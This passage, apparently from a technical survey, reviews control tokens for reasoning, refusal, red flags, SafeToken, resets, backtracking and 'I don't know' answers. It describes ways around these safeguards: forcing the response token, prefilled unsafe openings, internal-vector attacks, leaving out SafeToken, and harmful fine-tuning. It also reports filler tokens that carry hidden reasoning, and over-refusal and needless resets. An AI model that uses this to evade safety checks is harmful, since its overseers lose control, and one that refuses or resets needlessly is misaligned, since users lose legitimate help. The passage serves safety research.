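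Researchers with access to the model's internal vectors can recover some of what is missing. Brauer and colleagues multiplied the vectors at the filler positions by the output matrix to get a score for each vocabulary entry. They subtracted the average over many questions, summed the scores across layers and positions, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a second model. They tried two models in this role, and the better one recovered the intermediate values in 82 to 94 percent of cases. However, they had chosen tasks whose hidden steps were single numbers or names, and a plan to deceive someone may not correspond to any single token. The models also had no incentive to hide anything.

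### Opening, closing and skipping a reasoning block

Reasoning models write their chain of thought between two control tokens, one that opens a thinking block and one that closes it before the answer. (The section on role tokens covers text that imitates such a block.) The model normally generates the closing token itself, but the serving software can insert it instead. To skip the reasoning, the software starts the reply with an opening token immediately followed by a closing token, and the model goes straight to its answer.

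An empty reasoning block stops only the written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues used an empty block with Kimi K2.5, and filler still raised its accuracy on the equations from 31 to 46 percent. In another test, they gave the model examples containing filler and told it not to reason in words, and it wrote the filler itself in 71 percent of attempts.

A model can also learn when to reason in detail. In *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025), the model begins each reply with one of two control tokens, one for a short answer and one for detailed reasoning. Fang and colleagues trained the model to choose between them with a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same question.

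The difficulty is that one token decides the mode and hundreds or thousands follow it. If training averages over all the tokens in a reply, the mode token has a weight of 1/100 in a 100-token reply and 1/4,000 in a 4,000-token one. The choice of a short answer then gets a push 40 times as strong as the choice of a long one, regardless of which was better. Fang and colleagues split the objective into two parts, in outline

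J = α J_mode + J_answer,

where J_mode covers only the control token, J_answer covers the rest of the reply, and α sets the balance between them. This prevented the collapse that they saw with ordinary GRPO. On several math benchmarks, including MATH-500 and GSM8K, the trained model used long reasoning 50 to 90 percent less. Since the mode token is an output-side token, an operator could also shift the choice at run time with a logit bias.

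Newer models offer several levels of effort instead of an on/off switch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 refers to levels such as "high" and "max". The model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high", so more effort does not always help. The level need not be set with a reserved token. According to its model card, gpt-oss takes its level from ordinary words in the system prompt.

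### Does thinking make a model safer?

Thinking before answering should let a model notice that a request is harmful, or that one that sounds alarming is harmless. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this on four open-weight reasoning models with up to about 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 harmful prompts chosen to be difficult and 2,885 harmless ones.

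Ri and colleagues first trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal vector at the first token of the thinking block. The classifier's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random refusal above a random compliance, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first word itself predicted almost nothing. They point out that early predictability isn't necessarily a fault, because many requests are clear from the start.

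They then tested whether later thinking could still change the outcome. They cut each chain of thought off at various points, sampled eight final answers from each, and computed 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals. This is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they all agree. After only a fifth of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2. A comparison with thinking switched off suggests that the first fifth rarely changes the outcome either. The majority outcome was the same with thinking on or off for 70 to 97 percent of prompts. With thinking on, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three of the models tended to comply more with both kinds of request, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more.

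In 15 to 34 percent of the chains of thought, the model switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Between 71 and 92 percent of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer, so an overseer who reads a switch as the moment of decision will usually be wrong. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested.

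Existing defenses mostly made the models more cautious with harmless requests as well as harmful ones. One of them, SafePath, inserts a short safety reminder at the start of the thinking block. The reminder reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6 to 30.7 percent, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2 to 49.1 percent. Its chains of thought also contained 61 percent fewer changes of direction. Fine-tuning on examples of careful safety reasoning did not reliably help either. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on one such dataset, STAR-1, made it refuse far fewer harmless requests, but raised its compliance with harmful ones from 26.5 to 71.7 percent.

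## Tokens that announce a refusal or flag harmful text

A developer who wants a model to refuse less often usually has to change the share of refusals in the training data and retrain. Jain and colleagues added a refusal token to Llama 3 8B that lets the operator adjust a threshold instead.

### Choosing a threshold

The table shows how two values of the threshold T would treat three prompts, with invented probabilities for the refusal token.

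| Prompt | Correct behavior | p(refuse) | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request for help with a burglary | refuse | 0.97 | refuses | refuses |
| When did George Orwell write "The Invisible Man"? | refuse | 0.30 | refuses | answers |
| When did H. G. Wells publish "The Invisible Man"? | answer | 0.15 | refuses | answers |

Jain and colleagues give the example of a question that attributes a book by Wells to Orwell. Refusing it means pointing out that Wells wrote the book. At a high threshold, their model's output is instead that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

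The low threshold causes one false refusal, and the high one misses a needed refusal. T = 0.2 would get all three prompts right. But if the Wells question had scored 0.35, no threshold would work, because any value low enough to trigger a refusal for the Orwell question would also trigger one for the Wells question.

For the main experiment, Jain and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations with about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 near misses, which are prompts the model should answer even though they resemble ones it should refuse. Of the 1,379 test prompts, 1,000 called for a refusal and 379 were near misses. Llama 3.1 70B classified each reply as a refusal or an answer, and its labels matched human labels on about 91 percent of 150 examples. In 12 of the 13 disagreements, it labeled a qualified answer as an answer when it should have been a refusal under the rubric.

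They scored the models with

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts correct refusals, FP false refusals and FN missed refusals. Since almost three-quarters of the test prompts call for a refusal, a model that refused everything would score 2,000/2,379, or 0.841. The last column below is therefore as important as the F1 score.

| Training data | Token | F1 | Near misses refused, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
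| Conversations only | none | 0.644 | 1.3 |
| Conversations and refusals | none | 0.900 | 31.8 |
| Conversations and refusals | refusal token | 0.914 | 32.9 |
| Conversations, refusals and near misses | none | 0.918 | 18.2 |
| Conversations, refusals and near misses | refusal token | 0.940 | 13.3 |
| Conversations, refusals and near misses | five category tokens | 0.935 | 11.6 |

In these tests, the software sampled from the model without a threshold. With near misses in the training data, adding the token raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 and reduced false refusals. Without them, the token produced more correct refusals but did not reduce the false ones. The benefit also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1, F1 rose from 0.920 to 0.944, but with Mistral it rose only from 0.936 to 0.939, and false refusals went up from 12.1 to 14.5 percent.

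Setting T = 0.1 raised refusals of incomplete questions from 90.7 to 95.0 percent and false refusals of near misses from 13.3 to 22.8 percent. F1 barely changed, from 0.940 to 0.938, so an operator whose users mostly ask legitimate questions should not choose a threshold by F1 on a test set like this one.

In a smaller experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events after its training data ended. When they added only refusals, the model's refusal rate on ordinary trivia questions rose from about 0 to 15 percent. Adding one near miss (an answerable question about a dated past event) for each refusal prevented this increase.

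Testing different thresholds takes little compute because the software needs only one pass through the model per prompt and can count refusal tokens without generating replies. A model without a refusal token provides a rougher version of the same signal. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes adding up the probabilities of ordinary openings such as "I'm sorry", but someone has to list the openings by hand. Jain and colleagues found that a list of set phrases missed some of the ways their models refused.

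### One token for each kind of refusal

An operator may want a model to be strict about dangerous requests and relaxed about vague ones. To allow this, Jain and colleagues trained a version with one response token and five refusal tokens, one for each of these categories: unsafe requests, incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, requests for something the model can't do, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person with opinions or feelings.

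The operator selects the categories to adjust and sets a threshold T. The software finds the most probable of the five refusal tokens. If that token belongs to a selected category and its probability exceeds T, the software emits it. Otherwise, it emits the most probable of all six tokens, including the response token.

Suppose the response token has a probability of 0.55, the incomplete token 0.25, the humanizing token 0.15 and the safety token 0.05. With only the incomplete category selected and a threshold T of 0.2, the model refuses the question as incomplete. With only the humanizing category selected and T = 0.1, the model answers, because the humanizing token is above the threshold but isn't the most probable refusal token. Jain and colleagues also tried comparing the sum of the refusal probabilities, here 0.45, with the threshold, which is simpler but gives up separate control of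 each category.

They applied T = 0.1 to the humanizing category and to questions with no definite answer. Correct refusals rose from 85.2 to 90.1 percent in the humanizing category and from 85.6 to 93.6 percent for questions with no definite answer, while false refusals of near misses barely changed, from 11.6 to 11.9 percent. F1 increased from 0.935 to 0.946. The gain is probably somewhat optimistic because they chose the thresholds on the test prompts. Refusals of requests for things the model can't do also rose, from 85.4 to 89.2 percent, although they had not adjusted that category. This may be because the baseline sampled a token at random, while the threshold rule falls back on the most probable one.

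In another test, they blocked one category token at a time. This reduced refusals in the matching category with little effect on the others, but it did not work well for the humanizing token. Many prompts in that category ask for things like stock recommendations. The model can refuse those because it lacks current prices, can't see the user's portfolio, or because financial advice is risky, so it often used another category's token instead.

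It is less clear whether a model has separate internal mechanisms for these categories before it is trained with the tokens. Researchers study this with directions, which are vectors they add to a model's internal vectors to steer its behavior. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct. Yet adding any of them led to the same trade-off between correct and false refusals, and the differences mostly affected the style of the refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites other 2026 work in which fine-tuning with category refusal tokens produced separable directions that could control several categories. Training with the tokens may therefore create some of the separation that the operator later uses.

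### When the reply does not match the token

Jain and colleagues measured how often a reply didn't match its token. In their main test, the judge counted 1,019 replies that began with the refusal token as refusals and 29 as answers. Of the replies that began with the response token, it counted 277 as answers and 46 as refusals. The refusal token was therefore wrong about 3 percent of the time and the response token about 14 percent. Many of the replies that began with the refusal token but counted as answers came from the humanizing category. For example, the reply to a question about the model's opinion on climate change included a disclaimer that it had no personal opinions and then a summary of the scientific evidence, which the judge counted as an answer.

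The token made the model more consistent. Over five replies to each prompt, the model with the token either refused every time or answered every time for 87 percent of prompts, compared with 81 percent for the model without it.

No handler enforces the refusal token, though the serving software can record it or use it to notify the user. The model can still refuse when the software blocks the token, evidently because it also learned to refuse in ordinary words. The XSTest benchmark contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that models tend to refuse by mistake. Blocking the refusal token lowered the refusal rate from 90.5 to 63.5 percent on the unsafe prompts and from 16.4 to 5.6 percent on the safe ones. Someone who forces the response token therefore removes a sizable part of the protection, and Jain and colleagues assume that the provider keeps users from accessing this token.

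The token's probability is also an unreliable estimate of the chance of a refusal. The predicted and observed refusal rates differed by 0.27 on average, and dividing the scores by 2 before the softmax reduced the gap only to 0.23. An operator therefore has to find a suitable threshold by testing.

### Red flag tokens

A model generates its refusal token before it starts its answer, so the token can't flag an answer that later becomes harmful. In 2025, researchers therefore trained models to produce a red flag token whenever their own text was harmful or about to become so. The provider's software detects the token and can stop or withhold the reply.

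Ordinary safety training replaces a harmful answer with a refusal, which is a large change to what the model writes and can make it worse at harmless tasks. Red flag training tries to change only the probability of the new token. In outline, its loss is

L = a L_flag + b D_after + c D_harmless.

L_flag is −log p(flag) at varying positions in harmful replies, so reducing it makes the token more likely there. The other two terms use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. D_after compares the trained model with the original on the text that follows a flag, and D_harmless compares them on harmless conversations. For Llama 3.2 3B, the weights a, b and c were 3, 1 and 8, with the largest on D_harmless to protect harmless conversations.

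The middle term trains the model to continue after the flag as the original model would have, so a harmful answer continues unless the software intervenes. If the provider ignores or blocks the token, only the model's ordinary refusals remain. The protection also depends on users reaching the model through a website or an API and seeing only what the provider releases. If the provider streams the text, it may already have sent part of a harmful answer when the flag appears.

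The software can flag a reply even if the model never emits the token, by tracking the token's probability at each position and checking whether it ever exceeds a threshold. Longer replies then have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each position had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-token reply would have a 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 percent, chance of triggering at least one. Real positions are not independent, but a provider would still need to test its threshold on replies of realistic length.

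The researchers tested the method on three small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5. In all three, the token flagged nearly all harmful answers when attackers could sample many replies or influence how a reply began, and performance on ordinary tasks stayed close to the original. The training data contained only single exchanges, but the token's probability did not decline when the researchers placed harmful prompts after ordinary chats, in sequences of up to about 2,000 tokens.

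Attackers who could change a model's internal vectors did better. One such attack stopped the flag in Mistral and Phi but not in Llama. The researchers consider these attacks a worst case, since anyone with that much access can ignore the flag.

A provider might also let customers fine-tune a model, which can remove its safety training. The researchers stored the red flag training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the provider can add back afterwards. After harmless fine-tuning, adding the adapter did little harm to the model's performance. Llama's accuracy on school math rose from 24.1 to 61.0 percent with fine-tuning alone, and to 62.2 percent with the adapter added. After harmful fine-tuning, the adapter restored much of the model's ability to detect harmful text, but catching more harmful text still meant flagging more harmless text.

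A comparison version that could raise the flag only at a fixed position did about as well against most attacks, but after harmful fine-tuning it had a much worse balance between detection and false alarms. The evidence for letting the model flag text anywhere therefore comes mainly from the fine-tuning test.

A provider can use a separate guard model instead. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how to train one to find the first unsafe token in a reply. For each position in a training example, a language model continues the text several times, and a guard judges whether the completed replies are safe. This alone would mark some harmless beginnings as unsafe, because the model can continue them in a harmful way. A second judge therefore checks only the text up to each position, and training uses the first position that both methods mark as unsafe.

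Red flag tokens avoid the extra computing power that a separate guard model takes at run time, because the chat model that is already running produces them. But fine-tuning the chat model can damage its ability to flag harmful text, while leaving a separate guard model unchanged.

The model can also respond to its own flag. When the researchers put suitable examples in the prompt, the model reflected after a red flag, then either moved away from the harmful answer or corrected a false alarm. The harmful text stayed in its context, however, whereas the tokens in the next section delete such text.

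### SafeToken

SafeToken is an input-side token for reasoning models, and the serving software inserts it where the model's reasoning begins. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, developed it after comparing reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. At each position t, they measured a refusal signal

S_t = (1/L) Σ_l h_{l,t} · v_l,

where L is the number of layers, h_{l,t} is the internal vector at layer l, and v_l is that layer's refusal direction, taken from the chat model. While reading a harmful prompt, the two kinds of model had partly similar signals. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's signal dropped sharply and the chat model's stayed strong.

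The size of the drop varied a lot. Relative to the signal's average strength, the gap between the models widened by 20 percent in one pair and 189 percent in another. One reasoning model also showed a drop on harmless prompts. In the four reasoning models Ri and colleagues studied, a refusal measure was instead high at the first generated position, fell during the thinking and recovered toward the end. The two groups used different measures and mostly different models, so both patterns may be real, but a collapse at the first token is probably not a general feature of reasoning models.

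Changing the first token gives more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues tested models that nearly always started with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. Forcing them to start with "Safety" instead cut the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in a 7-billion-parameter one.

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve on using an existing word by adding a new token. They started its embedding as a copy of the one for "Safety" and trained only this embedding on 1,000 examples of careful safety reasoning. The larger model's embedding has 4,096 numbers, and training took minutes on a single GPU. The table compares the result with the original models and with an ordinary eight-token reminder, "Let's think about safety first." R1-8B and R1-7B are models that DeepSeek trained to imitate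 the reasoning of its R1 model. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Start of reasoning | Harmful prompts that succeed | Adversarial prompts that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | unchanged | 37.3 | 50.8 | 5.2 | 46.0 |
| R1-8B | reminder in words | 10.5 | 29.8 | 22.4 | 41.4 |
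| R1-8B | SafeToken | 2.2 | 23.2 | 11.6 | 42.9 |
| R1-7B | unchanged | 49.2 | 52.7 | 13.2 | 52.0 |
| R1-7B | reminder in words | 24.6 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 39.9 |
| R1-7B | SafeToken | 4.8 | 24.9 | 37.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | unchanged | 5.8 | 39.8 | 1.6 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | reminder in words | 0.3 | 18.4 | 6.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | SafeToken | 0.0 | 16.4 | 11.2 | 46.0 |

SafeToken made all three models much safer on plain harmful prompts, but it also increased false refusals, which nearly tripled in R1-7B. In R1-8B it clearly outperformed the written reminder. In Qwen3-8B the reminder was almost as safe, caused fewer false refusals and left the model better at science than SafeToken did, so a learned vector is not always worth the extra effort.

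Adversarial prompts still succeeded in 16 to 25 percent of cases. Yang and colleagues think these prompts keep the model from recognizing that a request is harmful. If so, a token that helps the model act on that recognition would do little to stop them.

The token's position is critical. When Yang and colleagues trained a token in the same way but put it in front of the prompt, 41.9 percent of harmful prompts succeeded with R1-8B, slightly more than with no token. Adding SafeToken to a model that already had other safety training usually helped or made little difference, but it raised the success rate of adversarial prompts from 0.8 to 11.3 percent in R1-8B trained with SafePath, the safety reminder described in the previous section.

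SafeToken affects only the model. Users don't see it, and because the software inserts it into every request, the provider learns nothing from it about any particular one. If the software omits it, the model behaves exactly as the original did, so anyone who runs a released copy can remove the protection by leaving the token out.

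## Tokens that undo text already generated

A language model normally cannot delete a token it has generated. Each token becomes context for the ones after it, so a reply that starts badly tends to continue badly. Red flag tokens mark harmful text but leave it in place. The tokens in this section let the model have that text deleted and then continue with something better.

### A backspace for single tokens

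*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) gave Llama 2 7B a backspace token, which deletes the token before it, to stop errors from accumulating. A model with a 1 percent chance of picking an unsuitable token at each step has only about a 13 percent chance (0.99^200) of writing 200 tokens without an error, and ordinary training gives it little practice in recovering from one.

When the model generates a backspace token, the software removes the last token and rolls back the key-value cache, which stores the internal vectors for earlier text so that the model doesn't have to process that text again. The model then continues as if it had never written the deleted token.

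To teach the model to use the backspace, Cundy and Ermon inserted random tokens into the training text and put a backspace after each one. They measured how closely the model's text resembled human text using MAUVE, a score where higher is better. With ordinary training, the model scored 0.85 without the backspace and 0.84 with it. It scored 0.91 with both the backspace and a new loss that more heavily penalizes text unlike the training data. The comparison doesn't include the new loss without the backspace, so it is unclear how much the token contributed.

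### Discarding the whole reply

Deleting a long harmful passage this way would take one backspace per token. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to generate a single reset token. The handler looks for this token in the finished output and returns only the text after it. They reasoned that a model might find it easier to recognize harmful text after writing some of it than to avoid it from the start. When asked for a manifesto calling for violence, their Llama model wrote "Sure," followed by the reset token, and then asked the user to explain the request in a non-violent way.

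Each training example has a prompt x, a safe reply y⁺ and an unsafe reply. Zhang and colleagues cut the unsafe reply off at random points until a safety classifier judged the remaining beginning, u, to be unsafe. The fine-tuning loss is, in outline,

L = −log p(reset, y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x).

The first term trains the model to reset after the unsafe beginning and then write the safe reply. Loss masking excludes u, so training does not make the unsafe text more likely. The second term is ordinary training on safe replies.

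Preference tuning with DPO followed, using two kinds of pair:

- After an unsafe beginning, the better reply resets and continues safely, and the worse one continues the unsafe text.
- After a safe beginning, the better reply continues safely, and the worse one resets and continues with unsafe text.

Both replies in a pair start with the same text, so the probability of that text cancels out of the DPO objective. Training therefore compares resetting with continuing from the same point. However, no pair penalizes a needless reset that leads to another safe reply.

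The table gives results on 1,033 harmful prompts, along with scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness with a maximum of 10.

| Model | Training | Unsafe replies, percent | Prompts with a reset, percent | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | fine-tuning, no reset token | 5.3 | – | 6.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | fine-tuning, reset token | 4.8 | 0.2 | 6.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | fine-tuning and DPO, no reset token | 5.2 | – | 6.68 |
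| Llama-3-8B | fine-tuning and DPO, reset token | 1.5 | 49.9 | 7.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | fine-tuning, no reset token | 10.6 | – | 5.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | fine-tuning, reset token | 9.0 | 2.4 | 4.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | fine-tuning and DPO, no reset token | 10.8 | – | 5.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | fine-tuning and DPO, reset token | 6.1 | 60.6 | 4.96 |

In the preference-tuned models, the reset token cut unsafe replies from 5.2 to 1.5 percent for Llama and from 10.8 to 6.1 percent for Gemma. (Zhang and colleagues give Llama's baseline as 6.1 percent in their abstract, but their table lists that figure for Gemma with the reset token.) The same classifier selected the training data and judged these replies, so part of the gain may reflect its particular criteria.

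### How often the models reset

Fine-tuning alone did little because the models hardly ever used the token after their own unsafe text. Llama reset on 0.2 percent of the prompts, although 4.8 percent of its replies were still unsafe. It had learned to reset after the kind of unsafe text in its training examples, however. When an attacker supplied an unsafe beginning, the fine-tuned Llama reset 66.7 percent of the time and Gemma 56.7 percent.

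After preference tuning, the models reset on about half of the prompts or more. Without the token, they gave unsafe replies to only 5 to 11 percent of prompts, so many of the resets were probably unnecessary. In one case, the model refused with the words "I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Dave", then reset and refused again.

Unnecessary resets take time. On the harmful prompts, users of the Llama model waited about a second longer for the first word of the final reply, and the system produced about 12 percent fewer useful tokens per second. On ordinary prompts, the model rarely reset, and its speed hardly changed.

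An operator can reduce these drawbacks with a negative logit bias on the reset token. A bias of −5 lowers a reset probability of 0.9 to about 0.06, but lowers a probability of 0.999 only to 0.87. In the experiments, this bias removed most of the slowdown and kept safety at a similar level. A bias of −20 doubled the rate of unsafe replies.

The results so far are for decoding that always picks the most probable token. With random sampling, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 5.2 to 14.4 percent in the Llama baseline, but only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent in the model with the reset token. Over ten samples per prompt, the baseline gave at least one unsafe reply to 66 percent of the prompts, and the reset model to 16 percent.

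Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the model's weights but could not write the reset token or change its probability. Attacks that supplied an unsafe beginning to the response succeeded 85.0 percent of the time against the Llama baseline and 2.6 percent against the reset model. An attack designed to suppress the token succeeded 21.0 percent of the time. The most successful attack on the reset model used long prompts unlike anything in its training and succeeded 37.0 percent of the time.

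A model can also learn to recover without a special token. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) started some of a model's reasoning with flawed text that leaned toward complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching a good answer anyway. When its reasoning began with unsafe text, R1-8B gave safe replies 98.7 percent of the time after this training, 79.2 percent after reinforcement learning without the flawed beginnings, and 67.5 percent with the reset method. The methods differ in more than the token, so the comparison can't show that the token itself is a disadvantage.

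*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes another alternative, in which the software inserts the marker for the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. The model normally decides whether to refuse right after this marker, so repeating it can trigger a refusal.

### Deleting only the bad passage

Resetting is wasteful if a model has written several pages of correct code and one offensive comment. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the model correct just the comment. The model generates a backtrack token, repeats the offensive passage word for word, generates a replace token, and writes a substitute before continuing. As with category refusal tokens, each safety policy can have its own pair of tokens, so a medical researcher could switch off only the rule against giving medical information.

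Sel and colleagues tested this on 100 ordinary questions for which an attacker supplied a helpful beginning followed by the start of a toxic passage. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52 percent of cases after ordinary instruction tuning, 45 percent with a reset method and 9 percent with BSAFE. This reset method came from a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, so the result is weak evidence about the model that Zhang and colleagues trained. The test also closely resembled BSAFE's own training data. On 300 harmful requests from another benchmark, the attack succeeded 61.0 percent of the time after instruction tuning and 5.7 percent with BSAFE.

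The backtracking tokens can also protect a model during later fine-tuning. Wherever the original model gave these tokens a combined probability above 0.01, Sel and colleagues kept the tokens' probabilities close to their original values instead of training on the new text. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, attacks that supply the beginning of the reply succeeded 7.7 percent of the time on that benchmark, compared with 80.3 percent under an earlier method that protects only the first few tokens.

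Repeating the offensive passage takes time. A later version, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by having the model generate a category token, which names the kind of violation, and then a backtrack-by-X token, where X is the number of tokens to delete.

Suppose the model is helping someone with a broken internet connection, and each word or period is one token. It has written "Restart the router. Only an idiot skips this." The insult is six tokens long. The model then generates the category token for toxicity, the backtrack-by-6 token and "Then check the cable." The handler removes the insult and both control tokens, and the user reads "Restart the router. Then check the cable." If the model had generated the backtrack-by-5 token by mistake, the word "Only" would have stayed on the screen.

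The table compares what each method needs to remove the insult.

| Method | Tokens generated to remove the insult | Good tokens lost |
|---|---|---|
| Single backspace | 6 | 0 |
| Reset | 1 | 4 |
| BSAFE | 8, including the repeated insult | 0 |
| Backtrack by X | 2 | 0 |

Replies that needed a correction took an average of 72.6 fewer tokens with the new format and training than with BSAFE. Sel and colleagues estimate that this saves about 2.5 to 3.5 seconds per correction on hosted models.

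### New data and reinforcement learning

The training data changed as well. For BSAFE, a model had written both the questions and the partly harmful answers, which tended to be generic. In a comparison judged by Gemini 2.0, a model trained on BSAFE won only 28.2 percent of the time against a standard model. For the new dataset, BSAFE+, Sel and colleagues took good answers from the model they were going to train and inserted a harmful passage into each, so the correct number of tokens to delete and the correct continuation were known in advance. Models trained on BSAFE+ won 49.4 percent of the comparisons, which means their answers were about as good as the standard model's.

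Next came reinforcement learning, in which a second model, the critic, checked the model's own replies for violations. The rewards were as follows.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe reply without backtracking | +1.0 |
| Left a violation in place without backtracking | −1.0 |
| Deleted a passage that was harmless | −0.5 |
| Deleted a violation and continued well | +1.0 |
| Deleted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |

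These values determine how sure the model should be before it deletes a passage. Let q be the chance that the passage is a violation, and suppose the rest of the reply is safe and every correction succeeds. Deleting the passage yields q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and keeping it yields (1 − q) − q. Deleting is better when q exceeds 3/7 (about 43 percent).

The next table shows the effects of the data and reinforcement learning separately. The percentage of attacks that succeeded is given as a range across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

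| Training | Harmful text inserted mid-answer | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 68–81 | 24–28 |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 61–72 | 22–25 |
| BSAFE+ data | 3–6 | 14–17 |
| BSAFE+ data and reinforcement learning | 3–7 | 1–2 |

When attackers inserted harmful text into an answer, training on the BSAFE+ data alone reduced their success rate to 3–6 percent, and reinforcement learning did not reduce it further. This attack closely resembles the training examples. When the model received only a harmful request, any harmful text was its own, and reinforcement learning reduced the success rate from 14–17 percent to 1–2 percent. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that their fine-tuned models often reset after supplied text but needed preference tuning to reset after text they had generated.

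Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also teaches the model to avoid writing harmful text, but their test gives this limited support. When they blocked the backtracking tokens in a model with a 1 percent attack success rate, the rate rose to 18 percent, not far below the 22 percent for reinforcement learning without backtracking. The model was apparently still writing harmful text in many cases and then deleting it. The rewards do little to discourage this, because a corrected violation earns as much as a reply without one.

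The gains persisted with a less accurate critic. The main critic was about 98 percent accurate on 100 hand-made examples. With one that was 82 percent accurate, attacks using plain harmful requests succeeded 2 to 4 percent of the time.

### What deletion leaves behind

Text removed from the user's screen can still influence the model. After a reset, the unsafe beginning stays in the context, which Zhang and colleagues think can help the model write a safer reply. The backtrack-by-X handler also edits only what the user sees. In the router example, the user sees 9 tokens, while the model's context holds 17, including the insult.

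Some systems delete text from the context. In *PENCIL* (2025), three control tokens separate a model's intermediate reasoning from its result, and the handler removes the reasoning and keeps the result. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines this method with a memory outside the context. Both methods are meant to save space during long tasks.

Removing a passage completely is easy only while it is at the end of the context, because the software can then cut off the end of the cache. *KVEraser* (2026) explains that each token's stored vectors depend on everything before it. If the model has written more text after the passage, the software has to recompute the vectors for all of that text to erase the passage exactly.

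Text may also persist after an application appears to have deleted it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, found that agent software could remove a rejected step from its written record while the serving system kept it in the cache. In some models, the leftover text changed what the agent did later. Rebuilding the cache from the approved record, or cutting off the stale part, fixed the problem.

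Chat services without undo tokens face a related difficulty. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that led to a refusal, or clear the conversation, before continuing, because otherwise the refusals will persist.

As with red flag tokens, streaming can show the user harmful text before the software reacts. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), outside safety monitors can either let the service show text immediately and withdraw it later, or delay all text until they have checked it. A backtrack-by-X handler can compromise by holding back only the most recent tokens. With a buffer of 50 tokens and a model that writes 25 tokens per second, text appears two seconds late. If the model then deletes 80 tokens, the user has already seen 30 of them. For a reset token, only a buffer as long as the whole reply would be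 certain to hide the discarded text.

A buffer doesn't help once the model's output has caused an action. If an agent has sent an email, deleting the tokens that requested it doesn't unsend it, so the software has to catch the mistake before running the tool. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. If part of the call breaks a rule, the system discards tokens back to the last acceptable point and lets the model try again.

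## Tokens that say the model does not know

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes epistemic abstention, where a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, from refusing harmful requests. For example, a model may decline to name an obscure tennis player's birthplace because it doesn't know it, even if no rule forbids answering. When a model refuses to help with a burglary, it may still know how to commit one.

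To train a token that says the model does not know, a developer has to find out what each model knows, because one model has learned facts that another has not. A refusal token does not require this step, because the developer can list the requests it should cover and use the same list for any model.

### Moving probability to the IDK token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, built this test into the training loss. They added an IDK token (for "I don't know") to existing models and continued pretraining on ordinary text, with no questions and no labels. At each position, training compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next, the gold token. If the model's top prediction is wrong, part of the training target moves from the gold token to the IDK token. The share that moves is

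λ = Π (1 − p(gold) / p(max)),

where p(max) is the probability of the top prediction and Π is a cap, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.5.

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, and the loss at this position is

−0.7 log p(France) − 0.3 log p(IDK).

The model learns the right answer and also learns to give the IDK token some probability. If "France" had been the top prediction, λ would have been zero. λ is also close to zero when the model splits its probability evenly between a right and a wrong answer, so it measures how wrong the model was more than how unsure it was.

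With Π at 0.5, the gold token always keeps at least half of the target, but the IDK token can still become the top prediction. For example, in hundreds of sentences about people whose birthplaces the model has not learned, each town is the right answer in only a few, while the IDK token gets a share of the target in most. Training can therefore give the IDK token more probability than any single town.

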